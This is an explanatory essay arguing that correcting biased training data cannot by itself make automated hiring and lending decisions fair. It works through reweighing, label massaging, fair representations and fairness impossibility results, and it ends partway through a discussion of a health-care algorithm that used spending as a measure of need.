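# Why correcting biased training data does not by itself make automated decisions fair

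## The argument, and the terms needed to follow it

Many banks and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan or a job. A program searches the records of earlier borrowers or employees for facts that went together with good results, then applies the pattern to new applicants. This often works better than human judgment. The *Introduction* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate than human underwriting.

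Records of past decisions reflect past prejudice and inequality, and a model trained on them tends to reproduce both. Researchers have therefore developed debiasing methods, which change the training data, or what a model learns from them, to reduce differences between groups. Reweighing, for instance, gives some records more weight than others so that group and outcome become statistically independent. Critics object that debiasing cannot by itself make decisions fair, because fairness depends partly on information the records never contained.

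### A job application and a loan application

A woman applies for a job in sales, and the employer wants to know how well she will do the work. Her file contains her college grades, an interview score, and the names and dates of her previous jobs, which show a gap of fourteen months. The file doesn't show that she spent those months nursing her father, or that she no longer has to.

A man applies to a bank for a car loan, and the bank uses his income, debts and payment history to judge whether he will repay it. The bank does not know that his sister has covered his rent in bad months and would do so again, or that his employer has decided to close the depot where he works. It overestimates the risk of lending to him by leaving out his sister's help and underestimates it by leaving out the closure.

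People readily think of such cases. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States about human and automated decisions. One participant mentioned young adults, immigrants and gig workers who have no long credit history. Another mentioned applicants who had a bad episode in the past but are "now in a better position".

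A construct is a quality that a decision is about but that nobody can observe directly, such as future job performance or creditworthiness. The idea of creditworthiness arose from the practical problem of extending credit to consumers, as the textbook's *Introduction* points out, and it is not a property that people simply have or lack. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for something else, and it matters what it stands in for. Years of experience are a proxy for knowledge of the job, which is a construct. The age at which a person began to program also gives an employer some information about skill, but it correlates with gender, so it is a proxy for group membership as well.

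Gender is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) sets out the American rules for lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex and marital status, among other grounds. Except in mortgage lending, the rules under the act also generally forbid lenders to ask about most of these.

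The data can lack two kinds of context. Unrecorded context exists when the decision is made but is absent from the data, such as the father's illness, the sister, or the closure that the depot's owner has already decided on. Future context arises after the data were collected. If the owner decides on the closure only next year, the bank cannot learn of it today by asking questions. Future context also includes the effects of the decision itself. For example, a high interest rate can help cause the missed payments that the bank feared.

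### How a model learns from records

The textbook's *Introduction* uses a deliberately simple hiring model. An employer has records of past recruits, each with two inputs (recorded facts that the model uses to predict) and a label (the recorded outcome that it predicts). The inputs are college grade average and interview score. The label is the recruit's average performance rating after two years. The model is a formula:

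predicted rating = a + b × grade average + c × interview score

Training means choosing the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings across all past recruits. The employer then applies the formula to new applicants and sets a cutoff based on how many people it wants to hire. A lender does much the same with a different label. In one large American credit dataset, the label was whether a person had fallen at least 90 days behind on any account, or had a new public record item or collection account.

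Real models use many more inputs and more flexible formulas, but the ideal they approach is the average label among all people with the same inputs. The same textbook's chapter *Classification* compares this to a lookup table. If the employer adds employment gaps to the inputs, the woman's score will reflect how past recruits with similar gaps turned out, whatever the reasons for those gaps.

The model also predicts the label, not the construct it is meant to measure. Construct validity is how well the label measures the construct, and training cannot determine this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that practitioners generally assume historical data encode the truth about the task, so any bias in the data can pass into the model "with a false claim of fairness".

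### The argument in four steps

1. Records contain only part of what matters to a decision about a person.
2. Debiasing changes only the records, or what a model draws from them.
3. Whether a decision is fair depends partly on facts that are missing from the records or have not yet come about.
4. So debiasing alone cannot guarantee that a decision is fair.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is close to a definition, but it has a consequence that is worth spelling out. Write x for an applicant's recorded inputs and u for everything relevant that nobody recorded. A model computes a score r(x). Debiasing replaces r with another function, r′, which may also take in group membership. It still does not take in u. Two applicants from the same group with the same x therefore get the same score, however much they differ in u. (Some methods add a random draw. That can separate the two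 applicants, but only by lottery.)

Information from outside the training data can solve this problem. Suppose an employer learns from an experiment that its managers rate older workers half a point too low. It can soundly correct the ratings by adding the half point back, because the experiment supplied information that the training records lacked. Without such information, the bias can be hard to notice. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that biased labels are likely to go undetected when the training and test data share the same bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a case that Sariola and colleagues encountered in data from a large audit study of age discrimination in hiring. After they equalized the rate of good labels across groups, the resulting models looked unbiased on the usual measures. When they corrected the labels in the test data, they found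 that an absolute disparity of 10% remained.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. Someone who defines a fair process as one that selects the same share of each group can reject it, since anyone can check those shares without knowing anything about fathers or sisters. That definition seems to leave too much out. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that chooses carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from another, while hiring the same share of each. The people it chooses carelessly do worse on the job, and their group acquires a bad track record.

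A richer notion of fairness has to cover at least two kinds of complaint, both of which appear in the literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. One is the comparative complaint that similar people were treated better. The other is that a person didn't get what they were due, regardless of how anyone else was treated, which some scholars would call a matter of justice rather than fairness. The woman with the gap could make either complaint, and both rest on facts outside her file.

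Debiasing is still useful. Adding back the half point helps every older worker whom the managers underrated, even if it does nothing about unexplained gaps. "Cannot guarantee" is also a weak conclusion, because almost nothing could meet that standard. A human recruiter who reads the same file lacks the same facts. The argument's practical importance depends on how often the missing facts would have changed the decision and whether they are missing more often for some groups than for others. Those are empirical questions, and the answers may well differ between hiring and lending.

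A more complete record is not always fairer, either. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, even though it might still help predict default. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, treat removing the bankruptcy as a moral choice about how to judge a person, with little bearing on accuracy.

### Constructs, observations and decisions

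Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) expressed premise 3 mathematically in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They describe a decision process as a set of mappings between three spaces. The construct space contains people as they really are with respect to the task, with a distance that measures how alike any two of them are. The observed space contains the measurements taken of them. The decision space contains the outcomes. In their hiring example, an applicant's knowledge of the job belongs to the construct space, years of experience to the observed space, and productivity once hired to the decision space.

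The step from constructs to observations can go wrong. A measurement may be noisy, mix several constructs, or be unrelated to any of them. Some constructs may not be measured at all.

Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space. Formally, if the distance between two people in that space is at most ε, the distance between their decisions should be at most ε′. A model, debiased or not, only maps observations to decisions. Friedler and colleagues show that it can guarantee this kind of fairness only if distances between people in the data are nearly the same as the true ones, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get". A rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar abilities in the construct space whatever the data show. It supports a different aim, equal treatment of groups, and many debiasing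 methods rely on it.

The definition covers some of the cases above better than others. The woman and an equally able applicant with no gap are close in the construct space but far apart in the data, so a model that penalizes gaps treats her unfairly. The man whose depot is closing looks just like a borrower with a secure job in the data, though their real situations differ. Friedler and colleagues set no requirement for people who are far apart in the construct space, so approving both men is not unfair by their definition, though the loan to the first may be a bad one. The definition covers future context even less well, because the construct space holds a person's true features "at the time chosen for the decision", and these don't include a closure that nobody has yet thought of.

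*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) restates a later version of the scheme, which separates inputs from outcomes, and gives examples that suit lending. A recorded input, the debt-to-credit ratio, stands in for the construct of frugality, and a recorded outcome, loan default, stands in for the construct of creditworthiness. There is therefore a gap between construct and record in both the inputs and the label.

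### Two senses of "biased data"

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two things people may mean when they call data biased. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. It can come from the sample, as when a lender has repayment records only for people whose loans it approved. It can also come from measurement. For example, bank repayment records understate the reliability of people who borrowed and repaid informally, as immigrant communities have more often done.

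Societal bias can remain even when the data are perfectly accurate. If a hostile workplace keeps some employees from doing their best, their lower sales figures may be correct and still result from an injustice.

Correcting statistical bias means making the data match the facts, even if they are expensive to find. No such facts exist for societal bias, so whoever adjusts the data has to decide what a just world would have produced. Mitchell and colleagues think that some problems of this kind may have no technical solution. Often the records do not show which kind of bias is present. In the textbook's hiring example, one group has lower performance ratings. Prejudiced managers, an unwelcoming workplace and unequal schooling earlier on could each explain this, and the employer cannot tell from its data how much each contributed.

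### Three measures of fairness

Researchers usually judge the result of debiasing by comparing groups. In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. The model gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the lender approves those with 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, approved | 50 | 20 |
| – of these, repay | 40 | 16 |
| Score 0.2, refused | 50 | 80 |
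| – of these, would have repaid | 10 | 16 |
| Share approved | 50% | 20% |
| Wrongly refused, among those who would repay | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Wrongly approved, among those who would not | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same actual outcome rate in every group. The scores here are calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay and 20% of people with a score of 0.2 do. *Classification* explains that ordinary training tends to produce calibration, at least when the inputs reveal group membership.

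Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups, so rates of 50% and 20% violate it. Under a rule of thumb in employment, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes. Here, the lower rate is only two fifths of the higher one.

Error-rate parity means equal rates of wrong refusals and equal rates of wrong approvals between groups. It also fails, because a reliable borrower in group B has a 50% risk of refusal, compared with 20% in group A.

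The lender could reach demographic parity by approving 30 more people from group B, drawn at random from those with a score of 0.2. On average, 6 of them would repay and 24 would not. Both groups would then have a 50% approval rate, but their error rates would still differ, and only 44% of approved borrowers in group B would repay, against 80% in group A. In group B, 28 people would have a default on their record.

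Aiming for error-rate parity runs into a different obstacle. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, T the share of those people whom the lender approves, and F the share of the others whom it approves. Among approved applicants, the share who repay is

T × p / (T × p + F × (1 − p))

Suppose T is 80% and F is 20% for both groups. In group A, where p is 50%, 80% of approved applicants are good risks. In group B, where p is 32%, only 65% are. No adjustment can make T, F and this share all equal across groups unless p is the same in every group or the lender never approves a bad risk. Mitchell and colleagues describe these two exceptions, equal p and perfect prediction, as "two very different utopias".

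A real lender would also have trouble filling in the table. It never learns how many of the people it refused would have repaid, and outside mortgages it usually has no record of who belongs to which group.

Even a complete table would leave out a lot, because all three measures depend only on group, score or decision, and label. *Classification* stresses that the same figures can arise from a spiteful lender or from an unequal society. The measures also describe groups rather than individuals. In group B, 16 of the 80 people with a score of 0.2 would have repaid, but the model can't distinguish them from the other 64. They may differ in something the model has no data on, such as having a sister who helps with the rent.

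## How training data are debiased and what each method assumes

A developer can shrink gaps like the one between the lender's two groups by deleting inputs, changing labels, giving some records more weight, or constraining the model while it learns. In an example that fits most of these methods, an employer has hired 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. It now wants to use those records to train a model that predicts the label "hired".

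### Deleting the protected attribute

The simplest method is to delete the column for sex before training. This works if nothing else in the data reveals an applicant's sex, but usually something does. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call the discrimination that remains the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods. They trained models on several datasets with and without the protected attribute, and measured how much more often the favored group received the favorable prediction. Deleting sex cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points on Dutch census data, but on American census data, where the task was to predict high income, the gap went from 16.5 to 16.7 points.

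The employer could go on to delete the inputs that correlate most with sex. Each deletion also throws away information about the applicants, and in Kamiran and Calders's tests accuracy generally fell along with the gap. It can take many deletions, too. For a similar American income dataset, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports how well the other inputs gave sex away. Given one random man and one random woman, a simple model could tell which was which 93% of the time. The researchers had to delete seven of the thirteen inputs to bring this down to 57%, which is close to guessing. (Tests of redaction on real job applications come under "Traces of group membership that remain in an application".)

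### Changing labels or weights

Kamiran and Calders's own methods use the protected attribute during training in order to repair the data. One of them, which they call massaging, changes labels. The number of pairs to change is the gap times the number of men times the number of women, divided by the total:

M = 0.30 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15

The employer relabels 15 rejected women as hired and 15 hired men as rejected, which leaves 45 hires in each group. It chooses borderline cases, using a preliminary model to find the rejected women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that the law may treat this relabeling as training on falsified data.

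Reweighing leaves every label alone. Each record gets a weight that depends on its group g and its label y:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have group g and label y if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually have both. Half of the applicants are men and 45% of all applicants were hired, so under independence hired men would make up 22.5% of the records. They actually make up 30%, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

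| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Rejected men | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Hired women | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Rejected women | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

During training, the program multiplies the error on each record by its weight, so a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired man. The method is easy to apply, and the software toolkit AIF360 includes it as a ready-made step. The city of Amsterdam has used the method (see "Corrected models in use").

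Equal weighted totals do not guarantee equal predictions, because weights matter only where similar files led to different decisions. Suppose the job requires a license, and the employer hired every applicant who had one and nobody else. A flexible model will learn that rule whatever the weights are, because every record fits it, and it will still pick 60 men and 30 women.

For training programs that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others to get the same balance. A version that chooses borderline records to duplicate or drop cut the gap on the American census data from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

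Kamiran and Calders also prove that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In the hiring example, if a model predicts the labels perfectly and the employer keeps the total number of hires fixed, closing the gap lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30, or 15 percentage points, because 30 of the 200 decisions change. But "accuracy" here means agreement with the employer's past decisions. If prejudice drove those decisions, some of the 30 changes are improvements. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they keep the measure because any alternative would require assumptions about which records are wrong.

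### Three histories behind one table

At least three different histories could have produced the hiring table.

- **Prejudice.** Sixty men and sixty women could do the job. The managers hired all the able men and turned away half of the able women.
- **Experience.** The job really does need previous experience, which 60 of the men and 30 of the women had. The managers hired exactly those people.
- **The job ad.** Strong candidates made up 60% of the potential applicants of each sex, but the wording of the ad put off strong women. Of 105 strong women and 70 weaker ones who might have applied, 30 strong ones and all 70 weaker ones did. The managers then hired every strong applicant.

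The weights depend only on the four counts in the table, so they are the same in all three cases, though they may not be the right weights.

In the prejudice case, 30 women have false labels, and the extra weight on the women who got jobs roughly compensates for those labels. In the job-ad case, every label is true, but 75 strong female candidates are missing from the sample, and the extra weight compensates for their absence. This weighting helps if the employer writes a better ad. If the employer runs the old ad again, the women who apply will again be mostly weaker candidates, and the model may overrate them.

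In the experience case the labels and the sample are both accurate, and reweighing makes the data describe the applicants less accurately. The employer may still have a good reason to do it, for instance if other firms had kept women out of the jobs where people gain that experience. That reason would be a moral one about societal bias, and the employer could not establish by measurement that 45 hires is the right number for each group. Kamiran and Calders think their criterion is often too strict. They would let an insurer count a driver's past accidents even if this led it to refuse more men than women.

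Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that grants mortgages. If family support is more common in some ethnic groups, the bank can improve its predictions by using ethnicity as a proxy for that support. They consider this unacceptable, however profitable it is.

The employer therefore has to make an assumption when interpreting the data. The assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get" fits the experience case, and the one they call "we're all equal" fits the other two. Reweighing makes sense as a repair only if something like "we're all equal" is true.

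The choice can also have legal consequences. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) discuss whether European Union law would treat a fairness correction as a way to avoid discrimination, which is a duty, or as positive action, which it permits only within narrow limits. In *Kalanke*, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a policy that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy because an individual man's circumstances could still tip the decision in his favor. Weerts and colleagues argue that correcting a measurement bias should not necessarily count as positive action. If they are right, an employer who can show prejudice in its old decisions has a stronger case than one whose records reflect only a difference in experience, even though both would use the same weights.

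### Correcting labels through weights

Jiang and Nachum state their assumption openly. They suppose that true labels exist, that these labels already satisfy whatever fairness criterion the developer has chosen, and that a biased labeler has distorted them. The labeler is trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be while still showing a given amount of bias. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.)

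Suppose the criterion is demographic parity and women are the only protected group. It then follows that the labeler has divided every woman's odds of a good label by the same number. To undo the damage, one multiplies the odds by that number. Nobody knows it in advance, so the program searches for it:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Measure how far the model's selection rate for women falls short of the overall rate.
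3. Raise the weight of hired women and lower the weight of rejected women in proportion to the shortfall.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the shortfall is gone.

In the hiring example, the odds of being hired are 60 to 40 for men and 30 to 70 for women. If sex were the model's only input, the search would end at a factor of 3.5, with a weight of 0.78 for each hired woman, 0.22 for each rejected woman and 0.5 for every man. The weighted share of hires would then be 60% in both groups. Reweighing made it 45% in both because it adjusts the weights of men's records as well as women's. In the prejudice case, the correct share is 60%, so Jiang and Nachum's weights give a more accurate result.

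They prove that, if the assumption holds, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of applicants. They tested this on images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and gave the program only the target that 2s should make up 10% of its predictions. The model classified 88.2% of new images correctly without correction and 96.2% with the weights, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels.

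That recovery is impressive, but the experimenters knew that the 10% was right. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for able women. The method also assumes that bias cut the odds of all women by the same factor. If managers marked down only mothers, this assumption would be false, and the weights would help childless women whom the bias had not harmed.

Jiang and Nachum's tests on data about people are harder to interpret. On a German credit dataset, their weights cut the demographic parity violation from 0.077 to 0.014, while the error rate rose only from 24.9% to 25.2%. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the violation nearly vanished, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Both tests measured error against labels from the original data, so if those labels are biased, a model with a higher error rate could be either worse or better.

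### Inputs that do not reveal the group

Another family of methods rewrites the inputs. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, describes the goal as a "fair representation", which loses information about the protected group while keeping the rest. A common design trains two models against each other. An encoder turns each applicant's inputs x into a new set of numbers z, and a second model tries to guess the applicant's sex from z. The developer trains the encoder to minimize

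(error in predicting the label from z) − α × (error in guessing sex from z)

where α sets how much the second goal matters. If the encoder succeeds completely, z is statistically independent of sex, and then any rule that uses only z must select the same share of men and women on average. Demographic parity is built in.

In the experience case, 60% of men and 30% of women have the experience that the job needs. If the encoder's output, z, showed exactly who has it, z would also help the second model predict sex, so the encoder has to make z less accurate about experience. Some inexperienced women will then look experienced, and some experienced men will look inexperienced. In the prejudice case, the encoder need not misrepresent any of the 60 able people in each group, provided the inputs show ability in the same way for both sexes.

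The potential gain depends on how strongly the inputs reveal the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports an experiment with a cruder method, deleting the one input that correlated most with the protected attribute. This sharply reduced the gaps between married and unmarried people in the income data, where the inputs predicted marital status almost perfectly, but had almost no effect in an employment dataset where the inputs predicted race poorly.

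### Why the measures conflict

All of these methods need a definition of fairness to aim for, and the usual definitions conflict, as the lender example partly showed. Two mathematical results from 2016 establish exactly when these definitions conflict.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a score between 0 and 1 can meet three requirements at once only if both groups have the same rate of good outcomes or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. The requirements are that the score is calibrated in each group, that people with good outcomes have the same average score in both groups, and that people with bad outcomes do too.

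The core of the reason is short. Let p be the share of a group with good outcomes, a the average score of those people, and b the average score of the others. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Unless prediction is perfect, this rearranges to b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p). If p differs between the groups, b / (1 − a) must differ too, so the groups cannot have the same values of both a and b. In the lender's table, the scores were calibrated, but borrowers who would repay had an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B.

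Alexandra Chouldechova proved the version for yes-or-no decisions, which follows from the formula in the lender example. If p differs between the groups and the employer selects any unsuitable people, the two error rates and the share of suitable people among those selected cannot all be equal across groups. In the experience case, suppose the employer selects 80% of the suitable people of each sex, and 80% of those it selects are suitable. It then selects 12 of the 40 unsuitable men (30%) and 6 of the 70 unsuitable women (9%).

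In both results, p is the true rate of good outcomes, but the hiring table gives only the rate of a label. In the prejudice case, the true rate is 60% for both sexes, so correcting the labels removes the conflict. In the experience case, the conflict remains even with correct labels. Reweighing makes p equal for both sexes in the weighted data, so all the measures can agree there and still conflict among actual applicants.

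### Results when the bias is known

Debiasing can work very well when the kind of bias is known. Blum and Stangl (2019) offer the strongest mathematical argument for it in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They imagine two groups with the same rate of good outcomes, whose outcomes are equally hard to predict. They then damage the smaller group's records by dropping some and labeling some good cases as bad, and ask whether a program that sees only the damaged data can still find the model that is best on the true data.

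Their answer is often yes, if the program must satisfy equal opportunity, the half of error-rate parity that requires the model to select the same share of the people labeled good in each group. The guarantee assumes that data are unlimited, that the smaller group makes up at most a third of the population, and that the best model is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Under those assumptions, it covers any amount of either kind of damage, short of losing every good case. Without the constraint, heavy damage can lead the program to reject the smaller group entirely. The constraint prevents this because the program would then have to reject everyone in the larger group too, which would cause far too many errors.

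The constraint still works when some labels are false because the errors are random, so the able women who kept their good labels are a representative sample of all able women. Real prejudice may be more selective, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

Blum and Stangl also study a form of reweighing that raises the smaller group's share of good labels to match the larger group's. It recovers the best model when the only problem is missing good cases or the only problem is false labels, but it can fail when both occur together. Suppose a quarter of men are able, and so are 60 of 240 women. Only 60 of the 180 other women enter the data, and managers reject half of the able women. The records then show 120 women with 30 hires, the same 25% as for men. The method therefore sets every weight to 1 and changes nothing, although half of the able women have false labels. With slightly more prejudice,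 and a few able women missing as well, the program will reject all women.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, ask something more modest, namely whether a model that satisfies a fairness criterion on biased data still satisfies it on unbiased data. The answer depends on the error:

- If earlier decision-makers marked qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified, demographic parity and equal opportunity survive. Equal rates of wrong approvals do not.
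- If they marked unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified, demographic parity survives again, but equal opportunity generally fails.
- If the inputs themselves understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications, all of these criteria generally fail.

Decisions can get worse even while they still satisfy the fairness criterion. With the first kind of error, the lender in the model raises its cutoff for both groups, so fewer qualified people in each group get loans. The constraint still helped a lot in the simulation with American credit scores, because without it, even fairly low levels of added label bias would have led the lender to refuse every Black applicant.

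Tenev, an economist at an American bank regulator, tested several debiasing methods on 2,067,993 real mortgage applications from 2018. Lenders had denied 9.5% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 6.2% of the others. Tenev randomly changed enough Hispanic or Latino applicants' approvals to denials to double their denial rate, then trained models on the altered decisions to measure how much of the added bias each method would remove.

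| | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Others denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Altered decisions used for training | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Model that averages over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Model that takes the more favorable ethnicity | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Model with a penalty for association with ethnicity | 10.9% | 6.9% |

Deleting ethnicity removed little of the bias. The two methods in the middle train a model that uses ethnicity, then score each applicant once as Hispanic and once as not, and take either the average or the better result. Both removed more than half of the added gap. The penalty method came closest to the original denial rates, but partly by predicting less well. It ranked an applicant the lenders had approved above one they had denied about 70% of the time, compared with 79% for the averaging method.

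Tenev then added the same number of denials, this time by refusing applicants from the neighborhoods with the largest Hispanic shares. Taking the more favorable ethnicity now left two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants in place, because the added denials had affected people of every ethnicity in those neighborhoods. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better, but a lender would have to suspect bias by location to choose that method. Because the experiment used the original decisions as its benchmark, it could not detect any bias already in them.

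### Which data biases do the most harm

Knowing which faults matter most helps developers who can repair only some of the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares several faults on seven datasets, covering income, credit, employment, crime and medical images. The researchers introduced the faults into the training data, left the test data unchanged, and measured the gap between groups in the share of good cases that the model recognized.

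In the income data, mislabeling women's records widened the gap between men and women more than removing them did. Removing 80% of the women from training raised the gap only from 8 points to 9, and removing all of them raised it to 21. Mislabeling just a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners also raised it to 21, and mislabeling four fifths raised it to 52.

False labels did the most harm when group membership could be predicted from the other inputs, because the model could then learn to treat women's files differently even without a column for sex. In the employment data, where the inputs were only weakly related to race, mislabeling every good case in the disadvantaged group raised the gap only from 5 points to 9.

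An employer worried about having few records of women might therefore do better to check its existing labels than to collect more records from the same managers. When a fifth of the good labels were false, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of the differences were well within the variation between runs. The researchers suggest using scarce, carefully labeled records to test models rather than to train them.

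They also propose ways to detect each fault without clean data. For label bias, they compare how well a model separates good from bad cases in each group. This signal rose in nearly all the datasets when they added false labels, though hardly at all in one about reoffending. But they set no threshold for the signal, and they accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. An employer with the hiring table would need other evidence, perhaps from asking the managers how they chose or finding out who read the ad and didn't apply.

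## When the label measures something other than what the decision is about

An accurate label can still measure the wrong thing. A payroll record may give someone's salary to the cent, but salary is not the same as skill. Debiasing methods generally start from the label they are given, so if the label is salary and the decision is about skill, they only make the predictions of salary fairer.

### How to test a measurement

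Psychologists, teachers and political scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, called constructs, and Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply their methods to algorithms. An employer measuring how good its employees are needs an operationalization, a rule that turns things it can observe into a measurement of the construct. The simplest rule treats one recorded quantity, such as a supervisor's rating, as the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from mismatches between a construct and its operationalization.

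Even measuring height takes some assumptions. Write h for a person's true height:

measurement = h + error

The mean of many height measurements approaches the true height only if the errors average zero. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would still give the wrong difference between the sexes. For the same reason, an employer cannot remove label bias by collecting more ratings from the same supervisors.

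A reliable measurement changes only when what it is meant to measure changes. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, was scored by a model that judged teachers by their students' test results. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

Validity is the harder matter of whether the measurement captures the right construct. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, which an employer could apply to supervisors' ratings like this:

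| Aspect of validity | What the employer would check |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the ratings look plausible to people who know the staff? |
| Content | Do they cover everything that makes a good employee, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do they agree with other sound measures of performance? |
| Discriminant | Do they track something they shouldn't, such as friendship with the supervisor? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that supervisors didn't use, such as whether customers come back? |
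| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already believe about performance, such as that people improve with practice? |
| Consequential | What happens once pay and promotion depend on them? |

A measure can be more or less valid, and its reliability does not show that it is valid. Two supervisors who share a prejudice may give the same woman the same low rating year after year. Their agreement can also look like convergent validity, so Jacobs and Wallach warn against checking a measure against one that nobody has validated.

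### Three measures of a good employee

Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives the example of an employer that measures "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years. Salary contains some information about quality, since firms often pay more to keep people they value, but it also depends on the industry, the city and how hard someone bargained. Using it as the measure turns existing pay gaps by sex and race into differences in "quality" and leaves out any skill that earlier employers didn't pay for. If the woman who nursed her father did so within those three years, her fourteen months without pay would cut her average by 39%, though she may be no worse at selling.

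According to *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), commercial hiring tools often use manager reviews as a proxy for future job performance. These reviews leave out whatever the manager doesn't see, such as an employee helping new colleagues, and they also reflect the manager's own standards and prejudices.

Length of stay is an attractive label because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it doesn't measure the quality of the work. A poor worker may stay for years because no other firm will hire him, and an excellent one may leave after six months for a better job. If a woman leaves because her colleagues harass her, her short stay counts against her even though the failure was her employer's, and a model trained on this label may learn to give applicants like her lower scores.

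These labels can favor different groups within the same workforce. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied about 30,000 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain, which rated them on both performance and "potential". As Meredith Somers reports for MIT Sloan, women received higher performance ratings than men and were less likely to quit, but their potential ratings were 8.3% lower and they were 14% less likely to be promoted. A model trained on this company's data would therefore tend to favor women if it predicted performance or length of stay, and men if it predicted potential.

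Women's later performance is evidence against their lower potential ratings having been sound forecasts. *"Potential" and the gender promotion gap* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) quotes an abstract reporting that women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating, both on average and among those on the margin of promotion. Even after women beat the forecast, their next potential ratings stayed low. The researchers attribute 30–50% of the promotion gap to the difference in potential ratings.

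Later performance ratings are also a proxy, and supervisors may underrate women there too. If so, the potential ratings were even less accurate than the comparison suggests. The study could detect the problem because the company kept both measures and followed people over time. An employer with only the potential ratings could not have checked them this way.

### Medical spending as a measure of medical need

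The best-known case of a wrong label comes from American health care. Many health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programs that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used software product gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers also had diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims, so they could compare the scores with both health and spending.

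The software did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year, which the software predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, spending that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely causes, including the difficulty poor patients have in reaching care even when insured, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' biases. Whatever the causes, a sicker Black patient and a healthier White patient could have the same expected costs, and so the same score.

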